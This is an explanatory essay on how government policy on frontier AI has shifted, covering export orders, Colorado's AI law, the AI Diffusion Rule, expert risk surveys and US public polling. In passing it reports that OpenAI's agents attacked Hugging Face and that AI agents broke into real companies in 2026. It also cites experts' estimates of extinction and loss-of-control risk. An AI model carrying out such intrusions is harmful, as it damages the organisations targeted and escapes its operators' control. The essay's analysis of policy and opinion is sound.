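# How stable are government policies on advanced AI? Shifts of opinion, reversals of policy, and planning ahead

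## What counts as a stable policy, a reversal or a reactive response?

Government policy on advanced AI consists of the laws, orders, agency rules and voluntary agreements through which states try to govern the most capable AI systems. Governments have written many of these since 2023, and have delayed, repealed or revived much of what they wrote. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two released models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this meant disabling both models for every customer. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June but kept the option of reimposing it (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

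If a government withdraws an order restricting AI models, someone who thought the models were dangerous could call that a retreat, while someone who thought the order was a mistake could call it a correction. Words like "reversal", "stable" and "reactive" also imply approval or disapproval unless they are defined first.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. This wording is close to that in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, though *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that the field still has no single agreed definition. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) defines frontier models as highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Under that older definition, a model can leave the category because society's defences have improved, whereas under the relative definition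 it leaves only when somebody builds better models. Because the category changes under both definitions, a law that names a fixed kind of model may fit the frontier badly within a few years, even if the law is not amended.

### Thresholds, triggers and plans

One way to define the category is with a compute threshold, a cutoff based on how much calculation went into training a model. This is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) suggests using such a threshold to make the relative definition workable. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, long before anyone can test what the model does.

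Thresholds based on calculation measure capability only indirectly, because better algorithms reach the same ability with fewer operations. Companies then began to release reasoning models, which do much of their calculation while answering a question. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that thresholds from before that change would have missed models plainly at the frontier. What a developer should have to do after crossing a threshold is a separate question, and *From Principles to Rules* (2024) called the answer still unclear.

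A compute threshold is one kind of trigger, a condition that a government sets in advance and that requires or permits a stated action once it is met. Triggers can also apply to activities other than training, such as renting out computing power. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issued a rule on data centres that do this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity.

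A planned response is a measure whose conditions, powers or content a government settled before the event it responds to. A reactive response is one that a government designs after an event and because of it. Many measures mix the two. The June order drew on existing export-control powers, but it falls on the reactive side because of how the government used them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of those powers on a particular frontier model, and Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics and followed no transparent statutory process.

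To plan at all, a government needs people who can find out what a new model can do. This is the job of a safety institute, a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The American one belongs to NIST, the federal standards agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and assesses foreign systems. It also advises, but it does not license models, and a bad test result does not by itself stop a release.

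### Telling a reversal from its look-alikes

A policy reversal occurs when a government withdraws, replaces or does not enforce its own earlier policy, and this changes the policy's aim or its main duty, meaning what the policy requires somebody to do. A change only in the reason officials give is not a reversal, but it is worth noting because they can later use the new reason to justify a new duty.

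When a government adjusts a policy on new evidence, it keeps its aim but changes the means, and officials justify the change by how the old means performed. The November 2026 export rule contains an example. BIS still wanted to keep advanced computing power away from Chinese companies. It added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that chips would reach China through other countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). How strong the evidence of leakage was is a separate question. A government can also present a change of aim as a response to evidence, so it is necessary to check whether the aim has changed as well as read the official explanation.

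A delay changes when a policy takes effect, but not its aim or the duties it imposes. Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 consumer-protection law rather than a law on frontier models, was due to take effect in February 2026. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with reservations and asked the legislature to revisit it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts that legislators could not agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session could agree only to postpone the law to June 2026. This was not a reversal, because the postponement resulted from deadlock and left the law's aim and duties unchanged.

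Colorado then reversed its policy. On 14 May 2026 Governor Polis signed a law that, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, entirely replaces the original framework from January 2027. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* describes the new approach as narrower and based on notices. The original Act's duties never took effect. Delaying a law does not reverse it, but it gives opponents time to obtain a reversal.

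A pure renaming changes neither a policy's aims nor the duties it imposes. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the new term keeps the old statutory meaning for now and that the order imposes no obligations on private parties.

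The US safety institute is a less clear case. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and has since taken its present "Super Intelligence" name. With the 2025 change, the Commerce Department also gave a new reason for the body's existence. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* reports the department's complaint that national security had been used as cover for censorship and regulation. But the institute kept its core duty of testing models. NIST lists joint pre-deployment tests with the British institute under the old name, and evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in 2026. The institute's aim also shifted somewhat, since its tasks now include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. On the test, these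 changes fall narrowly short of a reversal.

Non-enforcement is the hardest to judge because the text of the rule doesn't change. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most advanced models (weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model). On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the compliance duties began, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that its officials would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. Commerce also described its action inconsistently, writing on its web page that it had "announced" a rescission and in the PDF of the same release that it had "initiated" one.

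A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Commerce's refusal to enforce the rule was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed because the refusal covered every company under the rule, applied to the future, and took effect without any further procedure.

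By the three questions, the reversal dates from May 2025, when officials stopped enforcing the licence duty and called the old policy "ill-conceived". The formal rescission on 19 November 2026 brought the text into line with what BIS had been doing for eighteen months. It also removed the control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. Officials reverse a duty in practice when they stop enforcing it against anyone, as a policy. An agency that is short of staff, or that lets one first offender off with a warning, has not reversed it.

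### What it takes to undo each instrument

How easily a government can reverse a policy depends partly on the policy's legal form. The table follows American practice, but in a parliamentary system, a government with a secure majority can often repeal a statute much faster.

| Instrument | Who must agree to undo it | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Nobody; any party can stop | A day |
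| Executive order | The president | A day |
| Agency rule | The agency, through a new rulemaking; Congress can object | Months to a few years; days where the agency may take comments afterwards |
| Statute | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber over a veto | Months at best, often years |
| Treaty | Usually the departing state alone | Often six months' to a year's notice |

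The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ranks lowest. Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on the same day as the naming order. After a meeting on 3 December 2026, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and would aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates make the promises easier to check, but the Accord carries no legal penalty for missing them. But Arnold & Porter say that voluntary commitments can over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

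An executive order directs the executive branch and lasts until a president revokes or replaces it. President Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office. An executive order cannot change a statute, however, and this limit matters in the dispute over pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement among the main attempts to override state AI laws in the year to November 2026, but no statutes. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that the administration lacks the power to override state laws by these means.

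Agency rules are supposed to be slower. Ordinarily an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and issues a final rule, which Congress then has 60 days to disapprove under special procedures. But procedure explains little of the eighteen months that the Diffusion Rule spent unresolved. The delay seems to have come from deciding what to replace it with. In May 2026 GAO knew of no step that Commerce had yet taken towards formal repeal. BIS eventually used an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency invites comments. It filed the rule on 16 November, and the rule was in force on the 19th.

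Colorado's Act shows that a statute is much harder to undo than a policy that can be reversed with a signature or a press release, though the legislature still rewrote the Act before it took effect. Undoing it took two years, a failed regular session, a special session and a working group of lawmakers and state officials. It also took outside pressure. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, the US Justice Department joined in, and on 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement. According to Broadband Breakfast, no court had ruled on the suits themselves when the legislature rewrote the law.

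A treaty can be easier to reverse than a major statute, even though it seems more durable, because a state can usually leave without the other parties' consent if it gives notice. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in November 2020 after a year's notice and was a party again by February 2021, thirty days after a new president applied to rejoin. Congress rarely repeals and restores a major statute that quickly. Unlike a statute, though, a treaty has other parties, who stay bound when one state leaves and may object loudly.

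### Why a planned policy need not be a stable one

Policy durability is how well a policy keeps its aim and force through changes of government, public opinion and circumstance. It depends on more than the policy's legal form. For instance, companies that have already paid to comply with a rule may defend it even if they once fought it. Planning is a separate property because it concerns when a government decided on a policy, not how long it keeps to that decision.

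| | Ended within two years | Lasted for decades |
|---|---|---|
| **Planned** | AI Diffusion Rule: licence conditions written in advance, never enforced | NATO's mutual-defence clause: in force since 1949, invoked once, in 2001 |
| **Reactive** | Restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5: 18 days | US Transportation Security Administration: created in November 2001 after the September 11 attacks, still screening passengers |

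The Diffusion Rule was planned in detail, down to its licences, exceptions and compliance dates, but a new administration still dropped it. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration in about ten weeks in reaction to one attack, and the agency has survived every change of president since. It now plans for future attacks as a standing part of its work.

A stable policy can be a bad one, and it does more damage each year it stays in force. If a legislature set a compute threshold before reasoning models appeared and never changed it, the law would be stable but would fit the technology less well each year. A reversal can also be a good decision. Lifting the June restriction was a reversal by the test, since promises of cooperation and reporting replaced a suspension, but it may have been right.

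## How have researchers, company leaders and legislators moved between dismissal and alarm?

Governments take many of their ideas about AI from elite opinion, meaning the stated views of researchers, company leaders, legislators and officials. People in this group may dismiss the risks of advanced AI because they doubt it will ever work, or because they expect it to work but doubt it will be dangerous. The earliest swing in government policy came entirely from doubt about whether AI would work.

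### The Lighthill report and Alvey

Early AI researchers made large promises. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Ten years later Marvin Minsky expected researchers to solve most of the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation, according to *The Lighthill Report 1973*, an unsigned online history. By the early 1970s the Science Research Council, which funded university science in Britain, worried that British AI research had not delivered. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) reports that the council asked Sir James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, for a review, saying it wanted an unbiased view.

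Lighthill's 1973 report supported work on automation and on computer models of the brain, but sharply criticised basic research on robotics and language. A later preface to an archived copy, *Lighthill 1973 Report*, describes a "massive loss of confidence" among British academics and their funders that lasted almost a decade. In *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Alan Bundy, who had come to Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971, blames the report for a drastic fall in funding in Britain and abroad. Wikipedia's *AI winter* makes the stronger claim of a "complete dismantling" of AI research in England, but also lists universities where the work continued, including Essex and Sussex.

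AI researchers disputed Lighthill's criticism at the time. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, debated him on BBC television in June 1973. In a review kept in the Stanford archive SAILDART (1974), McCarthy pointed out that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited no specific papers. *What is science for?*, a historical study of the report, argues that the council had given Lighthill preliminary guidance. It also traces his criticism to his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. So the cut followed partly from missed predictions and partly from Lighthill's view of what science should do.

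Rivalry with Japan helped to restore the funding. Japan had announced a large "Fifth Generation" computing project, and Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a £350 million partnership between industry and universities. AI was only one part of the programme, and that part grew out of a meeting of researchers in September 1982. A team from Manchester and Sussex evaluated the programme from 1983 to 1990, according to the University of Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018). The government did not fund a second phase. Officials were not acting on a belief that AI was dangerous, either when they cut the funding or when they restored it.

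### Superintelligence and Mars, 2014–2016

The dangers of AI became a subject of elite debate in 2014. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could pursue its goals in ways people could not stop. Elon Musk tweeted that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

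Most of the well-known critics of this view worked in AI, while Bostrom, Hawking and Musk did not do AI research. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The following year Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled 80 fellows of the field's main American association. A quarter said superintelligence would never arrive, and another two-thirds said it was more than 25 years away. Etzioni published the results under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", although he had asked them when it would arrive, not whether it was a threat.

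### The alarm of 2023

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In a letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research. On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the risks. He had previously thought that AI more intelligent than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer thought so. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

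Legislators took this seriously. At a Senate hearing on 16 May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed that a government agency license the most capable models. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that included licensing.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea that AI threatened humanity "preposterously ridiculous". Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues responded that the pause letter distracted attention from harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers.

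### The cooling of 2024–2025

In 2024 the debate turned to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Hinton and Bengio supported it, while LeCun, Ng and the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li opposed it, as did OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, eventually wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Musk supported it. The Democratic-controlled state legislature passed the bill, but Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it in September.

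Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, an investor's newsletter from late 2024, uses Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as an example of the change in mood. In 2023 he had warned Congress about AI and biological weapons, and in 2024 he published a 15,000-word essay about how much good AI could do. His emphasis had changed more than his views, because he wrote in the same essay that most people underestimated both the benefits and the risks. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, concluded that advocates of regulation had tried to achieve too much in a brief period of political attention and had left behind an organised opposition.

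Altman's change was larger. In May 2025 he told a Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to make companies get government approval before releasing a model, though he had proposed something close to that two years earlier. By then the Republicans had won the Senate, and Ted Cruz, who favoured light regulation, chaired the committee. Blumenthal and Hawley had not changed their minds, and in September 2025 they introduced a bill to require testing of advanced models.

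OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users found it a smaller advance than they had expected. Altman said that investors were overexcited about AI, and commentators began to talk of a bubble. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called the new model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Marcus had also signed the pause letter in 2023, so he worried about the models even though he doubted their abilities. Warnings continued too, and in October 2025 Hinton and Bengio signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it.

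### The alarm of 2026

The alarm that followed the Mythos release and the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face came largely from people who had built these systems. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's models with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

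The International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton told the BBC 10 percent within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites much higher figures from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50 percent with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, at a reported 70 percent within three years if nobody regulates or slows development. These figures cannot be averaged because they cover different periods and are based on different assumptions about government action.

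The renewed alarm also led to an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and an essay by Amodei on 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Amodei called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to bringing in the evaluators regardless of what others did. Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026).

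Mark Zuckerberg implied three days later that the whole industry did not need to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed out Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security. Marcus disputed that OpenAI's newest model was artificial general intelligence. LeCun, who has since left Meta, still considers fears of an AI takeover overblown. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he says the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will come to filter the information people receive.

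### Did the typical expert change position?

Most of the people in this history are famous, and journalists choose whom to quote. The best check on whether their views are typical is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, of researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. The group asks when there will be a 50 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Since 2022 it has also asked directly for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

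| Survey | Responses | Response rate | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median probability of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024, published September 2026 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

The 2022 and 2023 results come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The 2024 results come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report by Portfolio.

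Researchers clearly changed their minds about when machines could do every task. Their forecast moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the fourteen months around the release of ChatGPT. But they do not seem to hold these dates firmly. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead of every task, the 2024 answer was 2098, 56 years later, though the two events sound nearly the same.

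Researchers' estimates of risk did not follow the public mood. AI Impacts also asks how good or bad advanced AI will be in the long run, and the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2023, a year of widespread alarm, the mean fell from 14 percent to 9 percent, and the share of researchers who gave at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 percent to 38 percent. In December 2024, three months after the veto of SB 1047 and when alarm had been fading for some time, the median on the direct extinction question doubled.

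That doubling makes the shift in opinion look larger than it was. Many people answer such questions with round numbers like 5 or 10 percent, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few respondents change their answers. In 2023 about 47 percent of researchers gave at least 10 percent, averaged over three wordings of the question, and in 2024 51 percent did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a 2023 mean of 16.2 percent for the main wording, which rose only to 18.3 percent in 2024.

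Other answers gradually became more cautious. The share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 70 percent in 2023 and 72 percent in 2024. In 2023, 39 percent preferred faster progress and 35 percent preferred slower progress, and a year later both shares were 34 percent. But in 2023, 55 percent also said that concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

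Critics doubted that the respondents were typical. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the 2023 round. A reader commenting on Katja Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that unconcerned researchers may not have opened the survey, and that the 15 percent response rate was low enough for many of them to have been missed. Grace, who led the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, that respondents were paid, and that 95 percent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median of 5 percent. This makes it unlikely that researchers already very worried about AI produced the result, but it can't show how the 85 percent who didn't respond would have answered.

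The results also depend on which experts are asked and how the question is put. In a 2022 forecasting study that Grace and colleagues cite, AI experts gave a median 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, gave 0.38 percent. Portfolio also mentions an open-ended question put to more than 4,000 AI researchers, of whom only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about disinformation from day to day.

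All four AI Impacts surveys predate the events of 2026, and they probably include too few researchers from frontier companies, who now publish less at these conferences. Later polls are small or ask about something else:

- Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and almost 40 percent wanted development of the most advanced systems slowed. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.
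- The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of catastrophe by 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes them as split, with three mathematicians at 60 to 80 percent, others who called the risk low, and a third group who thought that nobody knew enough to estimate it.
- *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 272 experts in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030, but a financial loss of 100 billion dollars was enough to count as one.
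- In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviews with 25 leading researchers found them divided on whether AI that improves AI would set off runaway progress.

There is less evidence on how officials' views have changed. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local policymakers in the United States in 2022 and again in 2023. Democrats supported AI regulation more strongly in both years, but Republican support rose to a majority by 2023. This is evidence that officials' views shifted during the first alarm, though local officials do not write policy on frontier models. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, September 2026) reports a survey of how security professionals weigh the risk of losing control of AI against the pressure to deploy it. The survey was the first of its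 kind, so it cannot show whether their views have changed.

The typical researcher seems to have changed their mind about when advanced AI will arrive, but only slightly about how dangerous it is. The large swings in the debate came mostly from a change in who was heard. In 2023 newspapers quoted Hinton, in 2025 Cruz chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and in 2026 the staff of AI companies began to speak in public. Hinton and Bengio did change their minds. People inside the companies may also have done so since 2024 without it showing up in surveys, or some of them may have been worried for years. Coxon says that executives try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. Nobody outside those private conversations can check this, but if it is true, public statements are a poor guide to what executives believe.

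### Why do informed people dismiss the risk, or sound the alarm?

One explanation is that people respond to evidence. Hinton and Bengio both said that recent progress had changed their expectations, and researchers changed their predicted dates when ChatGPT appeared. Some evidence also supported the calm of 2024. Air Street Press noted that many of the attacks in that year's safety research worked only under contrived conditions, and that AI agents were too unreliable for most sophisticated misuse. By 2026 agents had broken into real companies. But Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, have followed the same developments since and still disagree completely. Evidence also doesn't explain why average estimates of extreme harm fell in 2023, a year of rapid and visible progress.

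Critics of the companies attribute both dismissal and alarm to commercial interest. Altman's turn against licensing fits this explanation, since requiring approval before release would have slowed OpenAI's own products. Air Street Press adds that companies had to raise money and get on with an incoming Trump administration, and points to Zuckerberg's donation to the president's inaugural fund. TVW reports that some sceptics suspect talk of doom could also help the companies by leading to rules that small competitors cannot afford. But most of the largest developers opposed SB 1047 or lobbied to weaken it, when by this reasoning they should have welcomed it. Commercial interest also doesn't easily explain the views of some individuals. Hinton gave up a job at Google to issue his warnings, and LeCun has held the same view at Meta and since leaving it, though he has also founded a company that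 is pursuing a different approach to AI. And because commercial interest can explain both a chief executive's alarm and his calm, it does little to predict which will come next.

Group identity explains why people keep a position better than why they adopt one. Leicht describes how opponents of regulation labelled its supporters "decels", for wanting to decelerate technology, and how critics of SB 1047 kept opposing it after its author had made real concessions. Workplaces may have a similar effect. Coxon said that the stakes were well understood at Anthropic, while many people at OpenAI had not taken them in. Audiences are also self-selected. People who came to a public event at Harvard on AI and extinction gave a median risk of around 50 percent before anyone had spoken, ten times the figure from the 2023 researcher survey. But group identity does not easily explain why Hinton broke with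 the view common among his peers, why Musk and Hollywood's actors' union ended up on the same side over SB 1047, or why researchers who had hardly thought about the subject still said 5 percent.

Failed predictions did the most damage in 1973 and mattered again in 2024. Leicht argues that some advocates had given policymakers an exaggerated sense of how soon AI would help people make pathogens. When tests showed that current models were of limited help, the advocates lost credibility they would need later. Air Street Press gives other examples, including the panic over AutoGPT, an early AI agent, and forecasts that deepfakes would wreck elections. These failures were fair reasons to discount specific warnings about the near future, but a year without a disaster can't refute a claim that the risk is 10 percent over a decade. Leicht also concedes that his argument is weaker if dangerous abilities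 arrive suddenly.

The cautious side has also made predictions that failed. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematics, but in October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical manuscripts by one of its models. Some of those results may contain errors.

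## Has public opinion swung in the same way?

Americans grew more worried about AI between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023, and the national average has hardly changed since. The best evidence comes from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation in Washington, which has asked large samples of US adults the same question since 2021. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table shows the percentage who answered "more concerned than excited".

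| Year | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 50–64 | Ages 65+ | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 41 | 43 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 43 | 45 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 59 | 61 | 59 | 46 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 56 | 59 | 55 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 52 | 56 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 47 | 59 | 49 | 56 |

The figures by age come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). The figures by party come from Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), which counts independents with the party they lean towards.

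The share of Americans who were mostly concerned about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, then stayed between 50 and 52 percent for three years. The surveys sampled a few thousand people, so changes of one or two points could easily be chance. During those three years, elite opinion cooled and federal policy reversed. In August 2024, five months before President Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order, 51 percent of Americans were mostly concerned. Five months after the revocation, 50 percent were, so a change in public opinion can't explain the reversal.

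Pew's latest survey came too early to measure most of the alarm about AI in 2026. Pew finished interviewing on 28 June, two weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and more than two months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

### What moved beneath the average

Average concern has held steady while age groups have moved in opposite directions. Adults under 30 were much less worried than older adults until 2024, but by 2026 a majority of them were mostly concerned. Concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell by 12 points after 2023. Most young adults use chatbots, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain their worry. Among all adults, chatbot use rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), but concern did not fall.

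The parties also switched places. Republicans were more worried than Democrats by 13 points in 2023 but less worried by 7 points in 2026. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45 to 63 percent, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties barely moved. People with strong party loyalties may be judging AI partly by who is in charge of it, and Trump has championed the industry. But Republican concern had already started to fall by August 2024, when Biden was still president, so Trump's return can explain only part of the change.

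Fear of job losses has grown more clearly than general concern about AI. McClain and Park report that 71 percent of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Democrats account for nearly all of the rise. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that 27 percent of workers in Gallup's annual survey worried that technology would make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

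### The polls of autumn 2026

Several organisations polled Americans after the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings from company staff. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, and 64 percent said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults on 9–13 October. In that poll, 57 percent called AI bad for society, and 33 percent saw a high risk that its growth would lead to human extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

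Pew's 52 percent in June and ABC's 57 percent in October can't be compared directly to show a rise in worry, because the two polls asked different questions. ABC's respondents had to choose between good and bad, and almost all of them did, while Pew offered a middle answer that 37 percent took. Reuters and Ipsos also asked about AI's effect on society in September, but let respondents say they were not sure. Only 39 percent called the effect negative and 11 percent positive, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The gap between that 39 percent and ABC's 57 percent could come entirely from the answers offered.

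Only repeated questions can measure change, and few cover the summer of 2026. The Reuters/Ipsos figure was 36 percent in August, so it rose three points in a month, which is within the sampling error for 1,277 respondents. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that in both spring and summer, 39 percent expected AI to affect the country badly over the next decade. Most people had heard the warnings, since 69 percent of the Reuters/Ipsos sample said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Perhaps the warnings changed few minds because so many people were already worried.

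The share of people who say they fear extinction from AI depends heavily on which answers are counted. Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. A headline writer can therefore truthfully report 17, 37 or 63 percent. These figures can't be compared with the median of 10 percent among AI researchers, who were estimating a probability, because people might disagree about whether a 5 percent chance of extinction is a high risk or a moderate one.

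### Problems with the questions

Three of the September polls asked about the pace of AI development, within about two weeks of each other.

| Poll | Choice offered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slowly? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
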